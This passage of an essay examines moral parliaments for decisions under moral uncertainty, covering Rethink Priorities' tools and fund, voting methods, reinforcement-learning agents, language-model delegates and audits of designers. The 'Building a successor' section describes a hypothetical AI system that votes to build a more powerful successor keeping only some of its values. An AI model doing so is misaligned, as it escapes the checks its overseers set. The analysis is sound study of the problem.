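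In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues applied the tool to public health and published the underlying numbers. Their parliament has six worldviews. The Social Engineer aims to transform health systems for the sake of future societies, and Rule of Rescue prioritises helping whoever is in the most immediate danger. Capabilities aims to give everyone the freedom and resources to flourish. The Utilitarian maximises well-being, the Libertarian puts people's own healthcare choices first, and Redress aims to make up for past injustices.

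In one of their cases, a local government has a grant to fight COVID-19 and five projects to spend it on. Clatterbuck and colleagues gave all five the same scale, so the scores differ only because the worldviews value different things. Multiplying out their numbers gives these scores:

| Worldview | Air filtration in schools | Mask mandates | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
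| Social Engineer | 0.151 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.346 | 0.016 |
| Rule of Rescue | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.310 | 0.002 | 0.059 |
| Capabilities | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.108 | 0.239 | 0.240 |
| Utilitarian | 0.246 | 0.608 | 0.300 | 0.665 | 0.591 |
| Libertarian | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.206 |
| Redress | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| Average | 0.147 | 0.171 | 0.142 | 0.223 | 0.201 |

The Libertarian's score for mask mandates illustrates the method and one of its weaknesses. The Libertarian gives autonomy a weight of 1 and general well-being a weight of 0.2. Clatterbuck and colleagues put the effect of mask mandates at −0.2 on autonomy and 1.2 on general well-being, so this dimension comes to −0.2 × 1 + 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Multiplying by the other dimensions gives 0.016. This is the Libertarian's lowest score, but it is still positive, so the delegate would rather spend money on enforcing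 mask mandates than leave it unspent, though an actual libertarian might well disagree.

Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting points is a poor way to represent absolute prohibitions. They think other ways of modelling deontology are promising, but haven't built them into the tool.

### Same delegates, different methods

With one delegate for each worldview, the result depends on the method. Vaccine outreach wins the Borda vote because no worldview ranks it lower than third. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC) gives the whole budget to vaccine research. In the marketplace, each delegate spends a sixth of the budget on her favourite project, so research and outreach get a third each, antivirals and air filtration get a sixth each, and mask mandates get nothing. Maximin, which picks the allocation that is best for the least satisfied worldview, spreads the money very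 evenly. My Favourite Theory gives no answer, since no worldview has more delegates than the others.

Approval voting divides the budget between the two vaccine projects, although only half the delegates approve of the result, apparently the Utilitarian, the Libertarian and Redress. Based on the scores in the table, these three would also have approved of giving outreach everything, or of giving research up to about 24%. All these allocations tie for first place, so the tie-breaking setting determines which one wins.

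MEC's preference for research depends on how it compares scores across worldviews. The Utilitarian gives full weight to almost everything, so its scores range from 0.246 to 0.665. Redress gives full weight to fewer things, so its scores range only from 0.049 to 0.097. The Utilitarian therefore has nearly nine times as much at stake, because multiplying by weights below 1 shrinks every score. If the designer rescaled each worldview's scores to run from 0 to 1, outreach would beat research by 0.59 to 0.44.

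### Different delegates, same method

Clatterbuck and colleagues report that nearly all the methods favour vaccine research once there are more Social Engineers and Utilitarians. They add that bargaining methods are more resistant to such changes because minority worldviews still control part of the budget. The table uses their scores to show what happens if the designer adds a second Libertarian, or instead gives the Social Engineer and the Utilitarian three delegates each. The last row assumes diminishing returns, so each extra dollar a project receives does less good than the one before.

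| Method | One delegate each | Second Libertarian added | Three Social Engineers, three Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda or ranked choice | Outreach | Outreach | Research |
| Marketplace | Research 33%, outreach 33% | Research 29%, outreach 43% | Research 60%, outreach 20% |
| MEC | Research 100% | Outreach 100% | Research 100% |
| MEC, diminishing returns | Research 31%, outreach 25% | Research 28%, outreach 30% | Research 41%, outreach 22% |

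Adding one Libertarian delegate moves the entire budget from research to outreach under MEC, but only about a tenth of it in the marketplace. MEC is much less sensitive when projects have diminishing returns. By default in the tool, a project's value rises with the square root of its funding, so quadrupling the funding only doubles the value. MEC then funds every project, and adding a delegate changes their shares of the budget by a few percentage points.

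Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* describes the same parliament with diminishing returns. Adding utilitarians and social engineers moved money towards the vaccine projects, but "perhaps less dramatically than expected", which seems to be largely a result of the square root. A user might conclude from those charts alone that the seats hardly matter, or, with diminishing returns switched off, that a single delegate can decide everything.

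The square root also gives clones of a project a larger combined share of the budget. Suppose the designer lists vaccine research as two projects, one for each of two laboratories, and gives both the original scores. Under MEC with diminishing returns, research's share of the budget rises from 31% to 47%. This is reasonable if the laboratories are pursuing separate ideas that each need money, but if they are competing to make the same vaccine, the increase comes only from how the designer listed the projects.

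### What the user can change

Users can change most of the numbers. On the website they can alter the weights of a worldview, the effects of a project, the number of delegates and the rate of diminishing returns. A spreadsheet also lets them add or delete worldviews, projects and dimensions. But it doesn't let them change the allocation methods, so they have to choose from the ones the developers provide.

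Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains the choices behind that menu. In approval voting, a delegate approves any allocation that gives her at least 80% of the value of her ideal one, though users can change this threshold. Borda and ranked-choice voting select a single project, so they cannot recommend splitting the budget. Borda is limited in this way to save computing time, since comparing every possible allocation with every other would be extremely complex.

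If the worldviews fail to reach a bargain, each spends its own share. Rethink Priorities chose this disagreement point partly because it suits groups such as charities with autonomous departments, though it acknowledges that the choice is less apt for an individual. It also wanted bargaining to contrast more with the other methods, which is useful in a teaching tool but a poor reason for a donor to accept the result.

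The tool's bargaining results rarely differ from the marketplace's, because worldviews with very different favourites seldom share a good second choice. The tool also can't model deals that play out over time. Rethink Priorities suspects that wagers, in which two worldviews agree to move money depending on what they later learn, would be among the most common deals in real moral bargaining. The tool's results are therefore weak evidence that moral theories have nothing to trade.

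The developers ask users what they value and have experts estimate how far each project promotes it. This stops a user's mistake about malaria from affecting the allocation, but the estimates can involve moral judgements too. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that "worse off" could mean poorest, sickest or historically marginalised. They suggest asking bioethicists independently what each worldview recommends, to see how often their answers agree.

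### How a survey became a parliament

Rethink Priorities also used the tool to model effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology, while 9.5% chose "other". Two thirds of the delegates therefore represent varieties of utilitarianism.

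The survey doesn't determine the remaining third of the roster. Rethink Priorities gave it to worldviews further from standard utilitarianism, including a large number of delegates for egalitarianism. The egalitarian delegates are meant to represent effective altruists who focus mainly on animals, although the survey question didn't offer egalitarianism as an answer. This may be a sensible way to include those people, but it means the seat shares reflect the developers' judgement as well as the respondents'.

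The parliament's options were nine hypothetical projects, three each for global health and development, animal welfare and reducing the risk of global catastrophes. My Favourite Theory strongly favoured the catastrophe projects. MEC divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI safety, because on some worldviews the stakes in each are enormous. Ranked-choice voting gave all the money to shrimp welfare. Approval voting, the marketplace and Nash bargaining all spread it more widely. Rethink Priorities concluded that no single portfolio was clearly favoured.

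Facts about the projects can matter as much as the method. The tool's Cassandra Fund tries to raise public awareness of existential threats. By default, its scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project, yet it doesn't rank particularly highly under most worldviews. If a user multiplies that scale by ten, the fund does well under MEC and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. The increase doesn't change the fund's score under a worldview that counts only people alive today.

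Nobody knows the right scale for such a project, because it depends on how long humanity will last and how good the future will be. Rethink Priorities says it chose default values that produced intuitive project rankings under the different worldviews. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it makes the results weak evidence of how projects should rank under each worldview. If the Cassandra Fund had come first under every worldview, the developers might have lowered its scale in response.

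They report that they spent many hours discussing the numbers and found it hard to agree, even though the tool was mainly for teaching and little depended on it. They also warn that deontologists may behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament, because deontologists may consider whether an act is permissible instead of how much value it produces.

### A fund that spends real money

Rethink Priorities has since used similar methods to allocate actual donations. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donors' money and divides it among eight existing funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. A quiz called the Donor Compass uses the same model.

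Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the choice of method can matter. A donor has $10 million and divides her credence between two worldviews that differ only in their attitude to risk. She gives 20% to a worldview that maximises expected value, which favours Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund. She gives 80% to one that places little or no weight on roughly the best 2.5% of outcomes, which favours GiveWell, a funder of global health. If she divides the money between the worldviews in proportion to her credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. Under MEC, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million.

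MEC favours Sentinel Bio because its score under the first worldview is 1.12 × 10³¹, which mostly represents future generations who would never exist if humanity died out. GiveWell scores about 20,000 under either worldview. Rethink Priorities comments that the 80% credence in the sceptical worldview makes no practical difference.

That is true at 80% credence but not at every level. Sentinel Bio scores −5.18 × 10²⁹ under the sceptical worldview, because its expected effect in the model is slightly harmful once the best outcomes are set aside. If the donor's credence in the first worldview is 5%, Sentinel Bio's average score is still positive and it gets all the money. At 4%, the average is negative and GiveWell gets all of it. Changing her credence within the range from 5% to 100% would not change the allocation.

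Rethink Priorities runs nine methods for the Cross-Cause Fund, assigns a credence to each, and takes the weighted average of the nine allocations. *Cross-Cause Fund*, which announces the first distribution, explains that the fund combines methods because none is universally accepted as correct. This is prudent, and it keeps any one method from controlling the whole budget, but somebody still has to choose the methods and the credences. If the donor in the example gave equal credence to MEC and to the proportional split, Sentinel Bio would get $6 million. Each further ten percentage points of credence in MEC would add $800,000.

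Marcus Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, has said that he chose the aggregation methods. He was replying to a reader of the organization's announcement who worried about the research team's backgrounds, because a project like this might involve hundreds of subjective decisions. In the reader's view, half the researchers had strongly advocated animal welfare work and none had a special interest in global health.

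Davis answered that the researchers on the reader's list were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader had started out in global health. He also argued that critics should point to particular numbers they think are wrong, since the assumptions are public. Publishing the assumptions makes the fund easier to criticise than a committee that follows its instincts. But an outsider looking for bias would have to examine 14 worldviews, nine methods and the estimates for eight funds, and each choice might look reasonable by itself. Davis thinks this complexity makes the model harder to rig, because often nobody can predict how changing an input will affect the result. That is some protection against deliberate rigging, though anyone with the model can change an input and see what happens.

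### Budget shares without a parliament

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has long divided its money among worldviews without using a formal parliament. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described this practice, worldview diversification, as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the organisation finds highly plausible. This resembles the moral marketplace, except that staff set the budget shares using their own judgement.

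*Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* criticises the resulting shares. It argues that the evidence strongly favours animal welfare among near-term causes, and that the grantmaker should raise animal welfare's share of this funding to a majority over several years. If the grantmaker disagrees, the post asks it to say how much weight it puts on pleasure and pain, how much more it values a unit of human welfare just because it is human, and what would change its mind. Users of a parliament tool would have to enter numbers much like these before getting any result.

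Emily Oehlsen, who led the organisation's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that the estimates were very uncertain. The comparison between helping humans and helping chickens depends on their moral weights, on whether suffering matters more than happiness, and on how many of each a grant would affect. She thought a tenfold difference was well within the margin of error.

Part of this disagreement may be about method. Suppose a worldview that gives animals substantial weight has 30% of the credence. In a marketplace, it gets 30% of the money whether its top charity is ten or a thousand times as effective as the best charity for humans. Under MEC, that difference could decide where the whole budget goes. So even if the critic is right about the effectiveness of animal charities, that supports a majority share only if the method lets such differences override the budget shares,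 or if the shares are wrong. If a grantmaker published its credences and its method, it would be easier to see which of these the dispute is about.

### Agents trained to be uncertain

Researchers have also built moral parliaments into AI agents, though only in very simple settings. An early example is Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each moral theory its own reward and trained agents in small simulated versions of the trolley problem.

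Adding up the rewards would have favoured whichever theory used the largest numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore proposed a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend only on its credence and not on the details of how it scores outcomes. They tried two voting rules that aim to satisfy this principle.

Under Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes in proportion to its credence and learns how to spend it in competition with the others. The rule is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no theory can do better by changing only its own votes, not the Nash bargaining solution. It could ignore the stakes. When there was only one decision to vote on, both theories had every reason to spend their whole budgets, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. The rule also tended to miss compromises that were no theory's first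 choice.

Variance voting did better on both counts but was vulnerable to irrelevant options. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a catastrophic action that no theory would ever choose, the agent acted differently. The same weakness explains how a hopeless grant application determined which charity Abdullah funded. Designers of AI agents may find it harder to notice, because an agent in the real world has an enormous number of terrible options that nobody would think to list.

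Ecoffet and Lehman could check these results because they had written the theories' rewards themselves and there were only a few possible actions. An agent in an unfamiliar situation would first need to work out what each theory implies about it.

### Language models as delegates

Language models are one way to do this, since they can describe what a theory might recommend in situations that nobody has scored in advance. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks discusses using moral parliaments in AI systems in his 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. *Automated Parliaments* argues for AI delegates on the grounds that people are handing more decisions to AI systems. Incompetent or immoral humans can make only so many decisions because they speak and act slowly, but AI systems don't have this limit.

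Unlike a committee of people, an automated parliament could keep up with those systems, but it would also repeat its designer's mistakes at the same speed. If Kira's delegates misjudge the clams, she can notice after one dinner and change the rules. A system that makes a million decisions a day could make the same mistake in all of them before anyone reviewed the first.

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes a system in which a language model assesses possible actions from consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical, social-justice and care-ethical perspectives. A formula combines the five assessments into a reward used to train a separate agent. The paper reports that this made the agent's behaviour more consistent and reduced the need for people to write ethical rewards by hand. The system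 has no bargaining between perspectives, so it is more like a panel of judges than a parliament.

It is hard to tell whether a language model represents a theory faithfully, but easier to tell whether a delegate represents a person faithfully. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues for distributing donated food. The system built a model of each participant's values, and the models voted by the Borda rule. Lee and colleagues tested the models against new choices the participants made. Models learned from participants' earlier choices predicted the new choices better than models the participants had specified themselves, and participants also preferred the learned models.

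Deontology can't make new choices for a designer to compare with those of a deontological delegate. She could check the delegate against textbook cases, but a language model has probably been trained on the textbooks, so correct answers would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar case. She could instead ask several deontologists to judge its answers. If they disagreed, she would have to decide which of them the delegate should resemble, or give each version of deontology its own seat.

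Using one language model for every delegate creates another problem, because the delegates may all make the same mistakes. Suppose five delegates vote by majority on an action that all five theories would reject if they knew the facts, and each delegate has a 10% chance of getting the facts wrong and supporting it. If their errors are independent, the parliament approves the action less than 1% of the time. If all five rely on the same forecast, and that forecast is wrong 10% of the time, the parliament approves the action 10% of the time, by a unanimous vote that would look like strong moral agreement to anyone reading the record.

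Running the delegates on different models would help, though less so if the models were trained on much the same text. The designer could also have the facts checked separately before the delegates see them, which is roughly how the Rethink Priorities tool treats its experts. Neither precaution has been tested much in practice, since no deployed AI system is publicly known to use a moral parliament.

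## Who writes and amends the rules

Somebody has to choose a moral parliament's rules, and that choice involves moral judgement. The Borda rule ignores how strongly a theory objects to an option, and treating inaction as the disagreement point favours theories that forbid harm without requiring help. A designer can be as unsure about these choices as about the moral questions put to the parliament. If moral uncertainty is a reason to consult a parliament, it seems to be a reason to consult one about the rules too.

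### The regress

The worry is that this never ends. The argument has five steps:

1. The rules of a moral parliament embody moral judgements, such as how far a few delegates' strong objections should count against many delegates' mild preferences.
2. Thoughtful people can be unsure about these judgements, just as they are unsure about moral theories.
3. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right shouldn't simply follow her favourite, which is why she convened a parliament.
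4. By the same reasoning, she shouldn't simply adopt her favourite rules. She should put them to another parliament, whose delegates represent rival sets of rules.
5. That parliament needs rules as well, so she needs yet another to choose them, and so on without end.

Suppose Kira is 40% confident in Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC), 35% in the Borda rule and 25% in head-to-head votes, and the delegates for head-to-head votes prefer Borda to MEC. Her dinner then depends on how her parliament on rules votes. If it decides by plurality, MEC wins and, on the invented scores, she eats the curry. If it holds a runoff between the top two, Borda wins by 60 to 40 and she eats the linguine.

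MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone faces an infinite regress. A person could be uncertain at any given level, but it doesn't follow that she could be uncertain at every level at once. They find it hard even to work out what uncertainty at the fourth level means. They sketch a stopping rule under which people go up the levels until they reach a question they are not uncertain about, then act on the answer. Someone who has never considered a question counts as not being uncertain about it.

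They concede that the sketch has flaws. It gives no answer to a person who is uncertain at every level, and it doesn't let someone act on a theory she has considered and finds 99% likely. It also rewards ignorance, since a designer who has never heard of the Borda rule may stop at plurality, while one who has studied voting theory must continue to higher levels. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that designers of AI systems who try to avoid arbitrary choices face a similar regress. She finds that existing strategies for stopping it are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

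Another reply is that the regress is real but can converge on an answer. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt 2024) cites work along these lines by the economist Philip Trammell. To adapt one of his examples, suppose Kira has 50% credence in each of two theories, and an option scores 0 on one and 12 on the other. She is also evenly split between two rules for combining the scores. One takes the average, 6. The other, more cautious, goes halfway from the average to the worst score, which gives 3. She then applies both rules to her uncertainty about the rules, treating 6 and 3 as the possible scores, and gets 4.5 and 3.75. Another round gives 4.125 and about 3.94. The two figures keep closing in on 4, so she can score the option without deciding which rule is right.

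Trammell proves that this works under certain conditions, but those conditions exclude much of what a designer has to choose. The rules must produce scores on a common scale, whereas Borda and head-to-head votes only produce rankings or winners. Every rule must also compromise between the scores it receives. If Kira gave 99% of her confidence to averaging and 1% to a rule that always takes the worst score, repeated rounds would pull the option's score from 6 towards 0. The rule with 1% of her confidence would determine the result, so the problem of fanaticism would recur at the level of rules.

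One can also deny that the rules need the same treatment as the theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out that every account of what to do under uncertainty imposes what the philosopher John Broome calls strict liability, meaning that it applies even to people who don't believe it. Even "Deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" applies to people who reject it. So some rule must be exempt from the demand for a further parliament, but this doesn't show which one. Supporters of MEC and supporters of plurality can each claim the exemption for their own rule, and a critic of the whole project can claim it for the true moral theory.

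The regress therefore doesn't stop anyone from acting, but the designer's choice of rules ultimately rests on her own judgement. That is tolerable for Kira, who decides only her own actions. A designer who decides for other people has more reason to find someone else to choose the rules.

### Letting the delegates amend the rules

The delegates are the obvious candidates to write and amend the rules. Suppose delegates for a coalition of theories hold 60 of 100 seats and a minority holds the other 40. They expect ten motions, each with two options, and the two sides prefer different options every time. The coalition values winning each of the first five motions at 15 points and each of the rest at 5, while the minority values the first five at 5 points each and the rest at 15. Under proportional chances voting without deals, the coalition expects 60 points and the minority 40. If they trade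 votes so that each side wins the five motions it values most, both get 75.

Before the first motion, a coalition delegate proposes to abolish proportionality and give the coalition every seat. If this passes, the coalition will get 100 points and the minority nothing. The table shows what each side can expect after this proposal.

| How the parliament decides the amendment | Chance it passes | Coalition expects | Minority expects |
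|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Two-thirds majority | 0% | 75 | 75 |
| Entrenched rule, so no vote | 0% | 75 | 75 |
| Real lottery, minority can only vote no | 60% | 90 | 30 |
| Real lottery, minority proposes its own takeover | 60% | 60 | 40 |

Supermajority rules protect large minorities much better than small ones. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 delegates can block any amendment, but in Kira's parliament the other ninety delegates could still expel the ten for Animal Welfare. She would need a threshold of 91 to protect them. Changing the threshold must require the same supermajority. If a simple majority can lower it, the coalition can do so and then abolish proportionality.

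High thresholds can also make mistakes hard to correct. Suppose an argument lowers Kira's credence in Human Welfare from 40% to 25%, and changing the seats takes a two-thirds vote. The forty Human Welfare delegates can block the change, because the other sixty are seven votes short. Entrenching the current seats would be worse, since nobody could correct them. Entrenching the principle that seats follow credences avoids this problem, provided that someone other than the delegates updates the credences.

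How well the lottery protects the rules depends on who may add options. When the minority can respond with its own takeover bid, the coalition expects only 60 points from proposing one, so it prefers to leave the rules alone. When opponents can only vote no, each side gains by moving first, and even the minority would raise its expected result from 75 to 85 points. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If the coalition can try again after each defeat, the old rules have only a 6.4% chance of surviving three attempts. A theory with a single seat would have an even chance of seizing the parliament within 69 attempts if nobody else tried.

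Bostrom's pretended lottery is riskier. The delegates may hold back because they believe the minority's counter-proposal has a 40% chance. But if the amendment reaches a vote, the designer counts the ballots by plurality and the coalition wins for certain.

Kira can avoid all this by not letting the imaginary delegates vote on how seats are allocated, since their vote is no evidence about which theory is true. But even if she bans constitutional amendments, ordinary motions can still have the same effect.

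### Building a successor

A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, raised the problem of ensemble stability, which arises when an AI system that combines several value systems by something like a vote is building a more powerful successor and considers giving it only some of those values. The value systems that would be kept favour the plan, and the rest oppose it. If those in favour have enough votes, the successor takes over, the excluded value systems lose their influence for good, and the old parliament's rules, though unchanged, no longer govern anything important.

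The commenter had worked on the problem at two workshops in Boston, where participants saw two possible solutions. One was a voting system that reliably never chooses such a successor, but nothing they tried worked. The other was a special rule for building successors, which needs a definition without loopholes.

That definition is hard to write because many ordinary acts create something that goes on making decisions. A donor's parliament could put her whole fortune into a foundation whose charter mentions only human health. An AI system could train a smaller model, hire a contractor with standing instructions or save a rule of thumb for later. The parliament could barely function if the special rule covered all of these, but if the rule covered only systems more powerful than the original, a majority could avoid it by building several weaker ones.

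Another participant replied that building such a successor is almost the same as forming a permanent majority bloc, except that under the lottery one draw then decides everything that follows. Delegates might therefore agree to reject all such proposals before knowing which would come up and in what order. But the participant expected some delegates to refuse to sign if they thought they could lock their opponents out first. In the example above, each side is in that position whenever the other can only vote no.

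Requiring every delegate's consent for a successor would stop lockouts, but one delegate could then demand concessions for approving a harmless upgrade. It seems better to require that any successor inherit the whole parliament, with seats still allocated according to the credences. The delegates would have to verify this, which may be difficult if the successor is more capable than they are.

### Following society's values

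A designer may prefer to leave the choice to society. Baum and Slavkovik observe that social choice attracts AI developers because people disagree about morality and have no agreed way to settle the matter. Developers can say they are only following what people want, not imposing their own ethics.

Seth Baum argues that designers must first settle whose values count (standing), how to measure them and how to combine them (aggregation), and that these are ethical choices. Suppose a hospital wants its software to follow people's values when it allocates scarce beds, either by favouring younger patients or by drawing lots. A majority of staff, 60 of 100, would favour the young, while a majority of patients, 120 of 200, would draw lots.

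If only the staff have standing, the software favours the young by 60 to 40. If patients count equally, drawing lots wins by 160 to 140. Suppose the hospital also asks how much the choice matters, on a scale from 1 to 3, and everyone who would favour the young answers 3 while everyone who would draw lots answers 1. Adding up the answers changes the result back, with 420 points for favouring the young and 160 for drawing lots. If the hospital hadn't asked about intensity, nobody would have known that they had to choose how to aggregate the answers.

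The hospital could claim to be following people's values in each case. It could also ask people to decide who should have standing, but it would first have to choose whom to ask. A developer who appeals to society faces the same regress. Baum's argument doesn't show that social choice is a bad method, or that all answers are equally good. Surveying patients about hospital beds is surely more defensible than surveying only the hospital's shareholders. But the reasons are ethical, such as that patients bear the consequences, and the developer has to be willing to give them.

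### Justifying the rules to the people they bind

Political philosophers have long discussed what a government may impose on people who disagree. Public reason liberals hold that it may enforce a law only if the law can be justified to every reasonable person. Barrett and Schmidt ask whether moral uncertainty supports this principle, and give four reasons to think that it does:

- When reasonable people reject a law, there is a significant chance that they are right.
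- Public reason liberals may be right that imposing such laws is disrespectful or undermines trust.
- Many moral theories hold that coercion needs a special justification, and no plausible theory says the same of a failure to coerce.
- The principle can set a low bar, which a law passes if everyone finds it better than nothing. The laws that fail are then the ones that somebody reasonable considers terrible.

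The low bar leaves room for compromise. In Barrett and Schmidt's example, two reasonable people both think that having no law would be disastrous. Both find Law 1 acceptable. One thinks Law 2 is great and Law 3 is disastrous, and the other thinks the reverse. Only Law 1 passes the test. If "great" scores 100, "acceptable" 40 and "disastrous" −100, MEC also selects Law 1 when the two views are equally credible, because Law 1 averages 40 while Laws 2 and 3 average 0. But once the credence in either view exceeds 70%, MEC selects that view's favourite law, which the other person considers disastrous.

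The disagreement is sharpest over beings whose moral status is in dispute. Barrett and Schmidt argue that someone with only 5% credence that factory farming is wrong should still find it disastrous in expectation, because it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. If a meat tax would greatly reduce the suffering, she may have to support it even though some reasonable people reject it. Future generations and people in other countries raise the same difficulty. Barrett and Schmidt therefore conclude that public justification carries weight, but that a government may override it when the stakes are high enough. The principle carries more weight the more people object and the more strongly they object.

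They assume maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) throughout, and suggest exploring bargaining approaches too. A moral parliament would probably override public objections less often than MEC would. In a parliament of 100 seats, a theory with 5% credence has five. Those five seats can't pass a meat tax under majority rule, and under proportional chances voting they give it a 5% chance if the delegates make no deals. Tying a theory's influence to its seats limits fanaticism, but it also limits what a parliament will do for animals against the wishes of people who think animals don't count.

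A designer could apply Barrett and Schmidt's low bar to the rules instead of to each decision. People who disagree about everything else might accept a parliament as better than no agreed procedure, even if its voting rule were nobody's favourite. This aim seems reasonable, but the designer must still decide whose objections count. Barrett and Schmidt say that the people counted as reasonable must largely overlap with those who have a significant chance of being right. A designer who applied this test would use her own credences to decide who may object to her using them. When the decision-maker is a whole society, Barrett and Schmidt leave open whose beliefs should determine its credences and how to combine them.

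### The case for choosing openly

None of this is a decisive objection to moral parliaments, because the alternatives have designers too. In *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, Robinson argues that any way of building an AI system to make decisions on which people morally disagree carries moral risk. She distinguishes political solutions to moral disagreement from epistemic solutions, which aim at the truth. A parliament fits the political kind if its seats follow public opinion and the epistemic kind if they follow credences. Robinson thinks one can defend either kind on moral grounds, such as procedural justice, or on pragmatic grounds, such as safety.

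Leaving a procedure unwritten doesn't remove the risk, because someone who relies on intuition also gives some considerations more weight than others, and may not know how much. In an explicit parliament, a critic can see that Animal Welfare has ten seats and argue for twenty. This is an advantage if the visible numbers are the ones that matter, but a critic who checks only the seats would miss a disagreement point worth another thirty seats to one side. Openness also does little for people who can see the rules but can't change them.

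### Checks on a designer

Outsiders can test a parliament without first agreeing on the right rules. The table lists eight checks. Researchers have tried several of them, though mostly on their own models.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules | Odd assumptions and errors | Drafts the designer discarded | Yes, Rethink Priorities |
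| Fix the rules before the options are known | Rules chosen to suit one result | Bias towards results the designer can foresee | No clear example |
| Vary the seats | Results that depend on small differences in credence | Theories missing from the roster | Yes, Clatterbuck and colleagues |
| Add clones of theories | Rewards for splitting a view | Bias that affects every copy equally | On paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt |
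| Add hopeless options | Scales that depend on irrelevant options | Good options left off the list | Yes, Ecoffet and Lehman, in simulations |
| Rebundle the motions | Results that depend on how the designer divides the questions | Questions she never asks | On paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt |
| Swap the voting rule | Results that only some rules support | Errors in the scores that every rule uses | Yes, Rethink Priorities |
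| Have independent teams build rivals | One team's unnoticed assumptions | Assumptions all the teams share | No clear example |

Publishing a parliament's design is the easiest check on its designer, but also the easiest to get around. Suppose she privately drafts five parliaments, each with an independent 30% chance of producing the result she wants. There is an 83% chance that at least one of them does, and she can then publish that one and not the others. Fixing the rules in advance prevents this if she doesn't know which motions are coming. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion wanted a similar constraint on the delegates, who would bargain behind a veil of ignorance about the decisions they would face. But someone who designs a parliament for allocating hospital beds knows roughly what kinds of decisions it will make, and can favour the young without seeing any cases.

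Varying the seats is most informative when the tester reports how many must move to change the result. If the No Pork delegates in Kira's parliament vote for the linguine under plurality, moving six seats from Vertebrate Welfare to Human Welfare makes the pork pie win by 46 to 44. Under the Borda rule, 21 seats must move. Few people could defend their credences to within six percentage points, so the plurality result deserves much less trust than the Borda result. But moving seats among Kira's four theories would not reveal that none of them gives moral weight to insects.

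Adding a hopeless option or a clone of an existing theory is an especially good test, because people who disagree about morality can often agree that the decision should not change. If listing a theory twice changes the decision, the parliament has a defect, whoever benefits. The tester must check that the copies are identical, since two similar theories may rank different options second. Passing both tests proves rather little, because a designer can pass them with a parliament that gives her opponents no seats.

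There is no agreed right choice of voting rule or bundling. If every plausible rule selects the same option, the designer's choice of rule didn't matter. If the rules select different options, the designer needs to defend the choice, but the test doesn't show which rule is correct. Testing one change at a time can also miss combinations that matter, and there are many to test. Five seat allocations, four voting rules, three agendas and three disagreement points make 180 possible parliaments.

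A designer might run all 180 variants and report how many support her result, but that count depends on which variants she includes. If four of eight variants support it and she adds four near-copies of one of those four, the share supporting it rises from half to two thirds. Someone else should therefore choose the variants.

Proofs can cover cases that no tester would think to try. Szabo and Modgil's 2026 result about context-dependent credences, for example, showed one way a parliament can reject an option that every theory prefers. But a proof about a rule can't establish whether a particular designer picked the rule for its effect. Dale and Saad suggest ways to develop and test a parliamentary approach to AI alignment, but there seems to be no published case of outsiders auditing a working moral parliament from its roster to its result.

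Independent teams would come closest to a full audit, since each would have to make every choice for itself. If teams with different moral outlooks built parliaments that reached the same decision, it would be hard to blame the result on one designer. Teams recruited from the same university department would provide much weaker evidence. If the teams disagreed, somebody would have to decide which parliament to follow or how to combine them. A cheaper version would hire one hostile team and ask it to reverse the result using only rules it was willing to defend in public. Reversing the result by moving six seats would expose a serious weakness, while having to expel a theory with 40% credence would give the designer a fairly good defence.
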